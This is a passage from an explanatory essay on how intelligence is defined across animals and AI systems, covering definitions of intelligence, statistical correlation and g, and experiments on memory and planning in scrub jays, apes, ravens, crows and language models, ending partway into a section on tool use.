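# Defining intelligence across species and machines: why memory, planning, self-awareness and tool use are only loosely correlated

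## What "intelligence" has been taken to mean, and what it is for two abilities to correlate

Intelligence usually means whatever lets a person, an animal or a machine learn, solve problems and reach its goals. Psychologists, biologists and computer scientists all study it but have not agreed on a definition. In 1986, Sternberg and Detterman asked two dozen prominent psychologists to define it, and the answers all differed somewhat, as Chollet recounts in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). In practice, people judge intelligence by signs such as a good memory, planning, tool use and self-awareness, but a person, animal or machine that shows one of these signs often lacks another.

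Clark's nutcracker, a bird of the crow family, stores tens of thousands of seeds each year in thousands of separate places, according to *Population-Wide Failure to Breed in the Clark’s Nutcracker (Nucifraga columbiana)*. It does not retrieve them all, and some of the rest germinate. But experiments reviewed in *Adding the neuro to cognition* established that food-storing birds rely more on remembered locations than on searching.

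A large language model is a program that learns from a vast body of text and produces text in reply. The best current models prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove, yet a model stops learning when its developers release it. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan and Taylor, 2026) points out that an agent (here, a program that uses the model to carry out tasks) can therefore work out a difficult request today and have to work it out again when the same request comes back tomorrow. Developers can attach an outside store of notes, which *LiveMem* (2026) likens to a notepad, but the model itself still retains nothing from the earlier task.

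The bird has a better lasting memory for its own experience, and the model is far better at mathematics. There is no obvious way to weigh these abilities against each other to decide which of the two is more intelligent.

### A line, a scale or a profile

On the threshold view, a being is intelligent if it lies above a single line. Few researchers defend the view in this simple form, though people assume it when they ask the everyday question "is it intelligent?" The psychologist Euan Macphail came close in the 1980s. Colombo, Scarf and Zentall (2021), in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, summarise his position as the claim that non-human vertebrates do not differ from one another in intelligence, in kind or in amount, and that humans stand apart because only they have a built-in device for language. Macphail did not deny that animals have some intelligence, so his threshold separates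 two levels of it. Most of the published commentary was hostile, and Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail’s Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, later used experiments on birds to argue that species do differ.

Others have preferred a single scale of intelligence with no special dividing line. Darwin held that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals "certainly is one of degree and not of kind". Leadbeater and Thornton (2025), in *Selection shapes diverse animal minds*, quote this sentence to argue against the ranking it encourages. In 1878 the American psychologist John Bascom put "Grades of Intelligence" in the title of a book on the animal kingdom, according to *The origin of the phrase comparative psychology*. Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, write that the dominant approach in comparative psychology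 still treats general intelligence as something that varies continuously across species. They object that researchers measure other species against humans and never the reverse, as when they ask whether crows are feathered apes.

The remaining option is a profile, which lists a being's level on each of several abilities without adding them up. Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues (2020) defend this option for animals in *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*. Chimpanzees seem to plan, since they build their night nests in the direction of the tree where they will feed the next morning. But unlike domesticated animals, they do not reliably follow a pointing human finger to hidden food unless they have had long experience of people. Bräuer and colleagues conclude that skills which cluster in humans need not cluster in other species, because each skill evolves under its own selection pressures.

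*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes profiling AI systems on ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities.) A system's score on each faculty would be the percentage of a human sample that it outperforms. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) already reports measured profiles, which differed in overall level but had much the same shape. Knowledge of facts and language were among the systems' strongest abilities, while planning of actions and object permanence, the understanding that a hidden object still exists, were among the weakest.

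These views can be combined. Burnell and colleagues single out systems that beat the median person on all ten faculties, which amounts to setting a threshold on a profile. In *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin want to replace the yes-or-no question with a space of many competencies. They still expect people to use the resulting profiles to decide whether to trust a system, which requires a cut-off even if intelligence has none.

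### Three definitions, and what each makes of the bird and the model

The widest definition in common use is a definition of cognition. The comparative psychologist Sara Shettleworth defines cognition as the means by which an animal takes in, processes, stores and acts on information from its surroundings, including perception, learning, memory and decision making. *The cognitive cell* applies this definition to bacteria, and *Unification of Mind and Matter through Hierarchical Extension of Cognition* extends it to plants. The nutcracker easily meets it. The language model fails only because it is not an animal. Without that restriction it would qualify too, since it takes in a request, processes it, holds it for the length of the session and acts by producing text or operating software.

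This definition therefore covers nearly everything and provides no way to rank what it covers, which is what many biologists want. Bräuer and colleagues, who work with a similarly broad definition, decline to separate simple from sophisticated cognition because they would first have to judge what counts as sophisticated. The definition is good for defining a field of study, but it doesn't help someone determine whether the bird or the model is more intelligent.

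Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, begins by arguing that skill at chess is evidence of intelligence in a person but not in a program like Deep Blue. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it with a mind that could have learned many other things. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, got its skill from its engineers and could not apply it to anything else. Chollet compares such a program to the ink and paper of a written proof, because the intelligence was in the process that produced it.

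Chollet argues that a system can be skilled without being intelligent, because engineers can build in the knowledge it needs or give it so much practice that it has seen something close to every case. He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. His measure is how much skill a system gains over some range of tasks, relative to what was built into it and how much experience it needed, with more weight given to tasks that are further from anything the system has met. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses this as the speed of acquiring a skill divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that went into it.

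The fraction has a large denominator for the nutcracker because natural selection built food-storing birds to remember their stores, so the feat counts for little in itself. The western scrub jay, which also stores food, shows a better sign of intelligence because it learns something new from a small amount of evidence. *Why might animals remember?* describes an experiment in which the jay changed its expectations about buried food after discovering that other food of the same kind had decayed at an unexpected rate.

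The model's theorem is harder to classify. The model trained on more text than any person could read, and Chollet warns against treating skill gained from so much data as intelligence. But that text did not contain a proof nobody had found, so the theorem departs from past experience in a way that a chess win does not. The theorem doesn't show how much data or how many attempts the model needed. The model is also frozen at release, so it acquires no lasting skill afterward. Tablan and Taylor, who work for The Memory Company, raised an agent's success rate by drawing rules from past episodes and storing them outside the model. Whether that counts as acquiring skill depends on whether the stored rules are part of the system. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they admit this is awkwardly like deciding that a person becomes more intelligent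 when handed a calculator.

Chollet's definition also has a practical weakness, because the test built on it, a set of abstract puzzles called ARC, may measure aptitude for that kind of puzzle more than intelligence in general. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises this objection and finds the opposite fault in definitions based on performance, which risk being so loose that existing systems trivially satisfy them.

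The best-known performance definition comes from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They kept the elements that recurred in psychologists' definitions, which were an individual, an environment it does not fully know, and a goal. In their definition, intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...". An agent is anything that perceives and acts. The measure combines the agent's success in every environment a computer could simulate into one number, giving simpler environments more weight. Unlike Chollet, Legg and Hutter do not lower an agent's score for built-in knowledge or practice. They treat memory, reasoning and planning as possible means to success, but do not require any particular set of them.

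Under this definition, the question about the bird and the model has an answer, because each has a number and the numbers can in principle be compared. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes that the scale runs from the simplest reactive agents to optimal ones, but that it cannot be used directly on any real agent. The nutcracker does well at feeding itself through a mountain winter, and the model does well in environments made of text. How much each success adds to the total depends on weights fixed in advance, and the total also covers environments that neither will ever meet.

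### Realists and pluralists

The choice of definition reflects a disagreement about whether there is a single correct one. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, call the two sides realists and pluralists. Realists think that intelligence is one capacity, that science can discover what it is, and that we can rank people, octopuses and programs by how close they come to it. Pluralists think there are many capacities with no common measure, each of which can be understood only in the setting that shaped it, so ranking different systems against each other is meaningless.

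Pluralists and realists disagree about what desert ants show. The ant gets home across featureless ground by keeping track of the distance and direction it has travelled, a method that would work badly in a forest full of obstacles and landmarks. Pluralists infer that there is no best way to navigate, only ways that suit a particular place. Realists reply that ants and humans solve the same problem, finding a good path under uncertainty, by different means. Pluralists answer that "path planning" is a label the observer applies, and that the ant has no such problem.

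That last step seems too strong. A researcher can release an ant and a person on the same ground and count how often each gets home, whatever either thinks it is doing, so the two can be compared on one task. The pluralist can still fairly ask why this count should be added to a count of theorems, and how the two should be weighted.

Pluralism has its own problem, which Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge. If every strategy that works in its niche is intelligent, then every surviving species is intelligent, and calling a species intelligent no longer distinguishes it from any other. Many researchers take a middle position. One can believe that a single capacity exists and still test each domain separately, because no universal test is available.

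In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly about whether human intelligence is general. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said that human intelligence is highly specialised and only looks general to humans. Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that the brain is general in the sense that such an architecture could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, replies that real brains have finite time, memory and attention, and so can handle only a sliver of the possible problems. Magnus Carlsen is very good at chess for a human, but ordinary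 programs play far better.

Much of this disagreement is about what "general" should mean, since Hassabis was talking about what is possible in principle and LeCun about what happens in practice. LeCun's side is not entirely pluralist either, because Goldfeder and colleagues propose speed of adaptation to new tasks as a measure, which is again a single scale. Chollet is also hard to classify. Oldenburg and colleagues place the ARC test with the realists, but Chollet calls general intelligence a spectrum "tied to" a scope of tasks, and holds that the value of one scope over another is entirely subjective.

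### What a correlation is

How much information a single score loses is an empirical question that depends on whether the abilities it summarizes rise and fall together. If good memory always came with good planning, one score could describe both. The correlation, written r, measures this tendency on a scale from -1 to 1. At 1, the two measures fall exactly on a rising straight line. At 0, they have no linear relationship, and at -1, they fall exactly on a descending line.

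The scores below are invented. Each group has five members, A to E, who take tests suited to that group. In the last group, each member is a species, and its score is the species average.

| Group | Test | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | Memory | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Five people | Planning | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Five people | Tool use | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Five jays | Memory | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
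| Five jays | Planning | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Five species | Memory | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Five species | Planning | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

To find r for memory and planning among the people, we take each person's distance from the group average, which is 3 on both tests, and multiply the two distances. Person A is 2 below average on memory and 1 below on planning, so A's product is 2. We then add up everyone's products. Someone who is above average on both tests, or below on both, raises the total, while someone above on one and below on the other lowers it. The products are 2, 2, 0, 1 and 4, which add up to 9. If the two rows had matched exactly, the total would have been 10, so r is 9 divided by 10, or 0.9.

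For abilities with the same names, the same calculation gives a correlation of 0.1 for the jays and -0.6 for the species, so the result depends on the group being measured.

A correlation therefore describes a group. The nutcracker has a memory and some capacity to plan, but a single bird can't show whether the two are correlated. A correlation found in one group also may not hold in another. A strong correlation between memory and planning across people is no evidence that the two go together across jays, and a result for individual jays doesn't show what we would find by comparing jays with pigeons and apes, or one AI model with another.

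Among the five people, tool use correlates at 0.8 with memory and 0.6 with planning. Every pair of tests correlates positively, a pattern psychologists call a positive manifold. The same pattern appears in real human test scores, where people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman took this as the sign of a general ability underlying all the tests, which he named g.

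Statistically, the general factor, g, is a single dimension that accounts for much of the shared variation in test scores within a group. For the invented people, the best single dimension captures about 85 percent of the variation in the three tests, so someone who knew only a person's position on it could guess all three scores fairly well. Among the jays, the best single dimension for memory and planning captures 55 percent, which is hardly better than keeping one test and discarding the other.

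Researchers have long disagreed about whether g is a thing in the mind or a convenient summary, and Oldenburg and colleagues see this as a repeat of the dispute between realists and pluralists. Louis Thurstone proposed seven primary abilities instead of one, J. P. Guilford proposed 120, and Howard Gardner proposed a set of separate "intelligences". Legg and Hutter point out that a general factor is compatible with several distinct abilities. A popular compromise puts g at the top of a hierarchy with more specialised abilities branching out below, so a person might have a high g and also an unusual gift for music.

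Chollet's comparison of g with physical fitness helps show the limits of what g can mean. If people do a sprint, a marathon, a swim and some sit-ups, their results will correlate, so a general factor of fitness will appear. That factor describes how people differ on tasks that people can do, so it does not imply that a fit person could cope on the surface of Venus. An ability that every member of the group has to the same degree does not contribute to the factor, however important the ability is, because the factor is calculated from differences within the group.

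The choice of members affects the correlation for the same reason. Among adults alone, memory may correlate only modestly with planning. Adding a few toddlers, who score low on everything, raises r sharply, even though the adults' scores haven't changed. A sample of AI models that mixes small old systems with large new ones can produce the same effect.

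## Memory and planning

"Memory" and "planning" each cover several abilities, so how closely test scores for the two correlate depends on which kind of memory researchers test and what they count as a plan.

### Kinds of memory

Working memory holds a little information for a short time while a person uses it, such as the running total when adding up a bill. Semantic memory stores facts. Most people know that Paris is the capital of France but don't remember learning it. Episodic memory is memory for events in one's own past. According to *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Fail a What-Where-When Task*, the psychologist Endel Tulving first defined it by its content (the time and place of a particular event) and later added that the person must consciously re-experience it.

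Brain damage can destroy one kind of memory and spare another. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (Davies and Clayton, 2024) describes Clive Wearing, a musician who lost part of his brain, the hippocampus, to a viral infection. He could still hold a conversation, play the organ and conduct a choir, but he forgot events within seconds. Other patients with damage to the hippocampus also lose their memory for events but keep most of their general knowledge. Normal ageing has a similar but milder effect, since episodic memory declines much faster than semantic memory.

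Birds cannot report whether they relive the past, so Clayton and Dickinson (1998), in *Episodic-like memory during cache recovery by scrub jays*, used the term "episodic-like memory" for what behaviour alone can show, which is that an animal remembers what happened, where and when. The term makes no claim about the animal's experience. "When" is the important part because ordinary association can account for "what" and "where". *Episodic memory in animals?* gives the example of a rat that learns to press a left lever for water and a right lever for food. The rat knows what is where, but it need not remember any particular occasion.

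### What scrub jays remember

Western scrub jays prefer wax worms to peanuts, but worms rot. In the 1998 experiment, each jay hid peanuts in one half of a sand-filled tray and worms in the other half, with 120 hours between the sessions. It got the whole tray back four hours after the second session, so the worms had been buried for either 4 or 124 hours, depending on which food the jay hid first.

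Some of the jays had learned in earlier trials that worms decay over the longer interval. For the test, the researchers removed all the food and replaced the sand so that the birds could not rely on sight or smell. Four of the five experienced jays in the analysis (80 percent) searched the worm side first when the worms were 4 hours old, and all of them searched the peanut side first when the worms were 124 hours old.

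The jays probably had not just forgotten where the worms were. Clayton and Dickinson also tested a second group of jays that had only ever found fresh worms, because the researchers swapped old worms for new ones before each search. All of these birds went to the worm side first after both intervals, so five days was not long enough to erase the memory. Later work makes forgetting even less likely. According to *Why might animals remember?*, jays can also learn the opposite rule and search for worms after a long interval but not after a short one.

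A recent attempt to repeat the experiment gave a weaker result. Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke (2025), in *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays*, used four trays and left two empty, so that a jay avoiding the worms would have more than one other place to look. They began with 11 birds, but only four completed both tests, mostly because the others would not hide food as the design required. After 4 hours, all four jays went to the worm tray first. After 76 hours, one went to the nut tray, one to the worm tray and two to trays where they had hidden nothing. This pattern looks more like forgetting than like knowing that worms rot.

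The searches over the first three minutes fit the original claim better. The jays searched the nut tray more after the long delay, but did not search the empty trays more. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, however, and with only four birds they were unlikely to be. Worsfold and colleagues say the data add confidence to the earlier findings, but the data add only a little, and the case for the jays still depends mainly on the older experiments.

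Those experiments were also stricter tests than most later ones. Davies and Clayton list three criteria for episodic-like memory: the animal must remember what happened, where and when; bind these into a single memory; and be able to use that memory flexibly. Later experiments have tested rats, apes, dogs, magpies and cuttlefish, among others, but mostly on the first criterion alone. There is little evidence that species other than scrub jays meet the other two.

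### Good at one kind of memory, poor at another

Researchers can also test memory for events by surprising an animal with a test on a detail it had no reason to memorise, so that it cannot have prepared a response. Pigeons, rats, dogs, cats and dolphins have all passed versions of this. Another approach is to test whether an animal remembers how it learned something, as cuttlefish do when they distinguish what they smelled from what they saw. Although these tests all aim at the same ability, Davies and Clayton report that a person's performance on one is not necessarily related to performance on another, and that people sometimes fail the what-where-when tests altogether.

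Memory for places can be excellent without any of this. Bräuer and colleagues write that some food-storing birds, including Clark's nutcracker and the marsh tit, can remember more than 100 hiding places after several months, far more than the average person could. Great tits, which steal from marsh tits, can memorise the hiding places just by watching them. A bird can do this by remembering where the food is, without remembering when it hid the food. Black-capped chickadees, which also store food, failed to remember "when" in a test that did not resemble their natural foraging.

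Chimpanzees have shown an equally uneven pattern. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Fail a What-Where-When Task* reports that they did not combine what, where and when information, and found rewards by associating them with locations. Yet the most famous animal result on working memory comes from a young chimpanzee named Ayumu. Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa showed him five numerals scattered over a touchscreen for about a fifth of a second before white squares covered them. Ayumu had to touch the squares in numerical order. He got about 80 percent of the trials right, while university students managed about 40 percent, and the 2007 paper reported that his memory was better than a human's.

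Ayumu had practised a great deal, but the students had not. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns gave two people long practice at the task, and both reached Ayumu's accuracy. Ayumu's performance still shows that a chimpanzee can match trained humans at holding a briefly seen pattern in mind, but not that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans.

### Planning, instinct and habit

*Great apes can defer exchange* describes planning as present action that an animal intends to serve a future goal unrelated to its current state or surroundings. Much behaviour that prepares for the future doesn't meet this definition. The National Wildlife Federation's *Planning for a Hungry Day* (2007) mentions migration, nest-building and hoarding by hungry animals, all of which can be automatic responses to innate or environmental cues. A young squirrel buries nuts in its first autumn, before it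 has seen a winter. Natural selection favoured this behaviour for its future benefit, but the squirrel need not anticipate the future to do it.

Habit can also look like foresight. A dog that fetches its lead every evening may do so because walks have always followed, without thinking ahead to the walk. Researchers try to rule out instinct by choosing tasks the species does not face in nature, and habit by examining the first trial, before the animal has been rewarded for the behaviour being tested.

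A stricter criterion requires an animal to act for a need that it does not currently feel. According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, only humans can do this. For example, a person who has just eaten a large dinner can still buy food for tomorrow's breakfast. An animal that stores food only when it is hungry does not meet the criterion, because its present hunger is enough to explain the storing.

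Researchers can test this by feeding an animal one food until it temporarily stops wanting that food. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* reports evidence from such experiments that Eurasian jays can provide for future needs that conflict with their present ones. Davies and Clayton count these jays, along with scrub jays, as clear evidence against the hypothesis. Squirrel monkeys also met the criterion, while rats and rhesus macaques appeared to fail. But Davies and Clayton add that some of the work has failed to replicate and that critics deny such experiments show real foresight.

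### Apes, jays and ravens

Tulving proposed the spoon test, which does not depend on changes in appetite. He based it on an Estonian folk tale in which a girl dreams of a party where she cannot eat the pudding because she has no spoon. The next night she takes a spoon to bed. An animal passes if it has met a problem that requires a tool, later picks up the right tool somewhere else, and keeps it in case the problem comes back.

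Mulcahy and Call (2006), in *Apes save tools for future use*, gave great apes a test of this sort. They first taught five bonobos and five orangutans to use a tool to get fruit from an apparatus, as Scientific American reported at the time. Next they blocked the apparatus and let each ape choose among suitable and unsuitable tools. The ape then had to go to a waiting room, and the researchers removed everything it had left behind. An hour later it could return to the apparatus, now unblocked. It could get the fruit only if it had taken a suitable tool to the waiting room and brought it back.

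The apes did this more often than baseline, and in another experiment they did it after a delay of 14 hours. They also succeeded when they could not see the apparatus while choosing. In a final control, apes that returned with the tool received food but did not get to use the tool. If reward for carrying a tool were all that mattered, they should have kept carrying it. But *What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018) reports that they brought the right tool in only 2 of 16 trials, and Science News' *Mental Leap* reported that two of the four animals never brought it.

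The following year, in *Planning for the future by western scrub-jays*, Raby, Alexis and colleagues (2007) tested jays with food instead of tools. The jays learned that they would get breakfast in one compartment and none in another. When they could hide food the evening before, they hid more in the compartment without breakfast. In a second experiment, each compartment offered a different food in the morning, and the jays tended to hide each food where it would otherwise be missing.

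This is sensible provisioning, but jays evolved to hide food. A jay with an inherited tendency to store food wherever it has gone hungry, or to spread different foods around, might behave the same way without thinking about the next morning. Canada jays, which also store food, did not behave this way.

*Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (Kabadayi and Osvath, 2017) avoids the worry about instinct by testing ravens on tool use and bartering. Ravens do not regularly use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild. Five hand-raised ravens took part, with four in each kind of test. In the tool test, a raven learned in five trials that a certain stone opened a box containing food, and had a chance to find out that some other objects did not. The next day it saw the box with food inside but had no stone. An hour later, in a different place, it could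 choose one object from a tray holding the stone and three useless objects. The box was returned 15 minutes later.

The bartering test was much the same, except that the ravens had 35 training trials in which they swapped a token for food. Kabadayi and Osvath then repeated both tests with a 17-hour delay, and with a small treat on the tray that a raven could eat at once if it gave up the tool or token. The percentages below come from adding up the individual birds' choices.

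| Test | Expected by chance | Chose the tool | Chose the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-minute delay | 25% | 89% | 99% |
| 17-hour delay | 25% | 94% | 100% |
| 15-minute delay, treat on the tray | 20% | 74% | 73% |
| No delay, treat on the tray | 20% | 100% | 100% |

After choosing an item in the 15-minute tests, the ravens used the tool in 79 percent of trials and exchanged 78 percent of the tokens. One female discovered in her ninth trial how to open the box without a tool, so the researchers left her out of the later tool tests.

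Kabadayi and Osvath think two details rule out simpler explanations. The ravens chose the useful object in all eight first trials, counting tools and tokens separately, and went on to use it in six. They had not yet been rewarded for choosing it in advance, so they could not have formed a habit of doing that. They also gave up the treat more readily when the larger reward was close, so they seem to have taken the delay into account. Kabadayi and Osvath conclude that ravens plan as well as great apes do.

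However, none of the tool experiments tests the Bischof-Köhler criterion, because an ape or a raven that likes the food wants it both when it picks up the tool and when it uses it. These animals had to choose a tool while the task was absent.

### Whether learned value is enough

Lind doubts that planning, in the sense of imagining the future, is needed to explain the ape and raven results. He argues that the animals learned during training that the tool or token was valuable and later picked it up for that reason. He built a computer model of this kind of learning and used it to repeat both studies with 500 simulated animals.

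The model stores a value for each action in a given situation, such as taking the token when it lies on the tray, and another value for each object or situation in its own right. Each value changes a little whenever the animal sees what comes next:

new value = old value + 0.2 × (value of what came next − old value)

In token training, the raven takes the token, meets the human, hands it over and gets food that Lind values at 6. After one round the human has a value of 0.2 × 6, or 1.2, while the token still has none. In the second round the token leads to the human, so its value rises to 0.24, and after the third round it is 0.62. Value spreads backwards from the food to whatever reliably comes before it. Ignoring a small penalty that the model applies to every action, the token's value reaches 5.98 after 35 rounds, as many as the real ravens had. Lind gives the small treat a value of 2,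 so a simulated raven will nearly always prefer the token. This looks like self-control, although nothing in the calculation represents a later exchange.

This weakens the argument from first trials, because training had already made the token valuable to the ravens before their first choice in the test. Learned value can also explain correct choices after a long delay, since animals remember the value of objects for a very long time. Lind explains the perfect scores in the test without a delay by noting that every correct choice could bring food straight away, whereas in the delayed tests only about half of the chances to pick up the object did.

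The model reproduced the main pattern in both studies, including the lower scores of the apes, which had less training than the ravens and no practice with the useless objects. In the bartering test, however, real ravens chose the treat more often than simulated ones. The model fit worst in the apes' final control, where the real apes brought the tool less often than it predicted. Lind suggests that the link between tool and food was unclear to the apes in that experiment. That is possible, but it was also the only experiment meant to separate his explanation from planning. The model does not cover jays hiding food, because it does not include changing motivations such as hunger.

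Osvath and Kabadayi had already replied to earlier critics by defining flexible planning as making decisions about futures beyond what one can currently sense, in areas where one has no inborn predisposition. Lind answers that his model meets this definition. The dispute is therefore partly about what "planning" means. Under that definition, both ravens and a short computer program plan, but if planning means imagining possible futures, we can't tell from the raven experiment whether ravens do it.

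*New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) reports a harder test. The team, which included researchers who had disagreed about animal planning, published its plan for the test in advance. In earlier tests, one object was always right, so an animal could succeed by picking whatever it valued most. The new test used three useful tools, each of which worked with a different apparatus. A crow saw one apparatus with food in it, then waited five minutes in another compartment. It then chose from a tray holding a stick, a stone, a hook, a ball and a piece of apple, and got to the apparatus ten minutes later.

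The crows first learned this sequence with an apparatus that required the stick, so in this setting the stick had brought food most recently and most often. The test trials then alternated between an apparatus that required the stone and one that required the hook. A crow choosing by learned value would have kept taking the stick, and a crow choosing at random would have been right about twice in ten trials. The four crows that reached the test scored 9, 7, 7 and 3 out of 10. Children under five choose at chance in a similar test, even though they remember which problem they saw.

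The crows could not have produced this result by giving each object a single value, because the right tool in one trial was the wrong one in the next. But they had learned in training which tool went with which apparatus, so remembering a particular apparatus could have prompted them to choose the matching tool without any thought of the future. Boeckle and colleagues consider such associative learning unlikely but admit that they cannot exclude it. They suggest destroying the apparatus in front of the crow before it chooses. If crows choose a tool because they expect to use it, they should then take the apple instead. Until someone runs that control, these three crows provide the best evidence that any nonhuman animal prepares for one specific problem and not another, but how they do it remains open.

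### Mental time travel

Many psychologists think that remembering events and planning for the future are one ability, which they call mental time travel. On this view, a person imagines tomorrow by recombining pieces of earlier memories. *Can animals recall the past and plan for the future?* (Clayton, Bussey and Dickinson, 2003) discusses a further claim, often made alongside this one, that only humans can travel mentally into the past or future. The two claims are independent, since memory and planning could share a mechanism in many species.

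The main human evidence for a shared mechanism comes from amnesia. Clive Wearing could neither remember his past nor imagine his future, and Davies and Clayton report the same in other patients with similar damage to the hippocampus. Brain scans of healthy people also show much the same activity whether they are remembering the past or imagining the future.

Rats provide more direct evidence that the same tissue seems to be involved in recalling one route and preparing another. Certain cells in a rat's hippocampus each fire when the rat is in a particular place. When the rat pauses, these cells sometimes fire in the order of a route it has already run. Before it sets off for a remembered goal, they can fire in the order of the route it is about to run, even when that route is new. In one experiment, rats received a single shock in part of a track. When they later approached that part, the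 cells fired in the order of the path from the rats' location to the place of the shock, and the rats avoided it.

But damage that removes two abilities at once shows only that both need something the damage destroyed, not that they are the same ability. The patients lost the ability to imagine scenes, which is narrower than losing all concern for the future. The Canadian patient K.C. had no episodic memory and could not picture his own future, but Donna Kwan and colleagues found in 2012 that he weighed smaller sums now against larger sums later much as healthy people do.

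The evidence from comparing species is even less consistent. The best evidence for episodic-like memory comes from scrub jays, which belong to the crow family, and the best evidence for planning also comes from that family, as a shared mechanism would predict. Rats have passed what-where-when tests, and rhesus macaques can remember the context in which they learned something, but both appeared to fail a test of whether they would provide for a need they did not feel at the time. Some researchers argue that rats do plan, based on how their brain cells fire. An animal can also fail a test because it did not understand the task, so these cases are evidence against a shared mechanism but do not refute it.

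Machines show more clearly that neither ability requires the other. A chess program such as Stockfish examines millions of positions a second and searches many moves ahead, but it needs no record of the games it has played. Training on past positions has shaped how it evaluates new ones, which is closer to semantic memory than to episodic memory. A security camera's recorder stores what happened, where and when, for weeks, but plans nothing. Like the chess program, Lind's simulated ravens store no episodes, yet they choose objects that will be useful later.

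Humans, and perhaps rats, seem to use some of the same brain mechanisms for memory and planning. This overlap, if it exists, is a feature of certain brains. It could make the two abilities correlate among people, but it gives no reason to expect a correlation across birds, people and programs.

### Memory and planning in AI models

A language model can draw on the past in three ways, which differ in what remains when a session ends. The first is its context, the text (and sometimes images) it can currently see, including the user's request and the conversation so far. This is roughly the model's working memory, although it holds far more than a person's. Once the session ends or the text no longer fits, the model has no access to it.

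The second is an external store of notes that lasts between sessions. A program saves text in a file or database and later adds the relevant parts to the context. If the program retrieves the wrong note, or none, the model behaves as though the earlier session had never happened.

The third is lasting learning, which means changing the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it produces. Developers do this during training, which gives the model a large store of facts, much like semantic memory. Because this learning stops at release, a model without notes resembles Wearing in that it has extensive general knowledge but keeps no record of recent events once they are no longer in its input.

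In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) gave language models a standard test of working memory. The player opens boxes to find a hidden token, which then moves to a box that has not held it before. Good players avoid reopening boxes they know are empty. A person has to remember the earlier moves, but a model receives each request afresh, so the researchers included the full list of moves every time. The models therefore had to use the information without having to retain it.

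The best models matched or beat the human volunteers on text versions of the task, but did much worse on pictures. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 out of 1 when the pictures came with text that added no new information, and several models scored close to zero on the hardest pictures. Eleven people averaged 0.90 without a list of moves and 0.98 with one. People mostly had trouble remembering, while the models had trouble using information they had been given. The ten models all date from 2025, so their scores are already old. The difference in errors is more interesting, because a single "working memory" score would hide it.

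Notes do not reliably fix this kind of problem. Haznitrama and colleagues let models use notes and hints like those a person might use, with mixed results. Notes help more when they supply missing experience from an earlier session, as in Tablan and Taylor's work on storing rules from past episodes. The scrub jay test is informative about jays because they cannot write anything down, but notes make it nearly meaningless for machines. A model with a dated log could easily report what it did, where and when, and work out that the worms must have rotted by now.

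Language models at first did poorly on planning tests. In 2022 Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues introduced PlanBench, a set of planning problems that includes puzzles about rearranging stacks of blocks one move at a time. GPT-4 solved about a third of these puzzles in 2023. A year later OpenAI's o1-preview, which wrote out long chains of reasoning before answering, solved nearly all of them, but only about half when the researchers replaced the ordinary words for blocks and moves with unrelated ones. The purpose of changing the words, like that of giving tools to ravens, is to avoid problems the solver may already be prepared for.

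Those figures are now out of date. A model that proves a new theorem has to organise a long argument, try different approaches and abandon the ones that fail. But planning in AI models is uneven as well. In the workplace profiles described earlier, planning actions was among the weakest abilities. Constructing a proof and deciding on a sequence of practical steps are both planning in the everyday sense, but success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

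A chess program searches through positions with a procedure its engineers wrote, whereas a language model mostly plans by producing text, such as a list of steps or a line of reasoning, which becomes part of the context for its next step. The language model therefore needs working memory to plan, but not episodic memory. If the task continues into another session, it also needs notes, because the plan is otherwise lost with the rest of the context.

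The Bischof-Köhler criterion has no obvious counterpart in machines. It requires an animal to override its current desires, and a program that books a user's train for next week has no desires of its own.

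## Tool use

The apes, ravens and crows in the planning experiments had to choose tools, and many people would call them intelligent just for using tools. Whether that is justified depends on what counts as a tool and whether animals that use tools are also good at other things.

### What counts as a tool

Benjamin Beck published the most influential definition in 1980, and in 2011 he revised it with Robert Shumaker and Kristina Walkup. Crain, Giray and Abramson (2013), in *A Tool for Every Job*, compare the two versions. The revised one sets four conditions:

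- The tool is an object outside the user's body. Beck originally required it to be unattached, but this ruled out a hook on a rope, so the revision also allows attached objects that the user can move freely.
- The user employs it to change the form, position or condition of something more efficiently. The target can be another object, another organism or the user itself.
- The user holds and directly manipulates the tool, either during use or beforehand, so a thrown stone qualifies.
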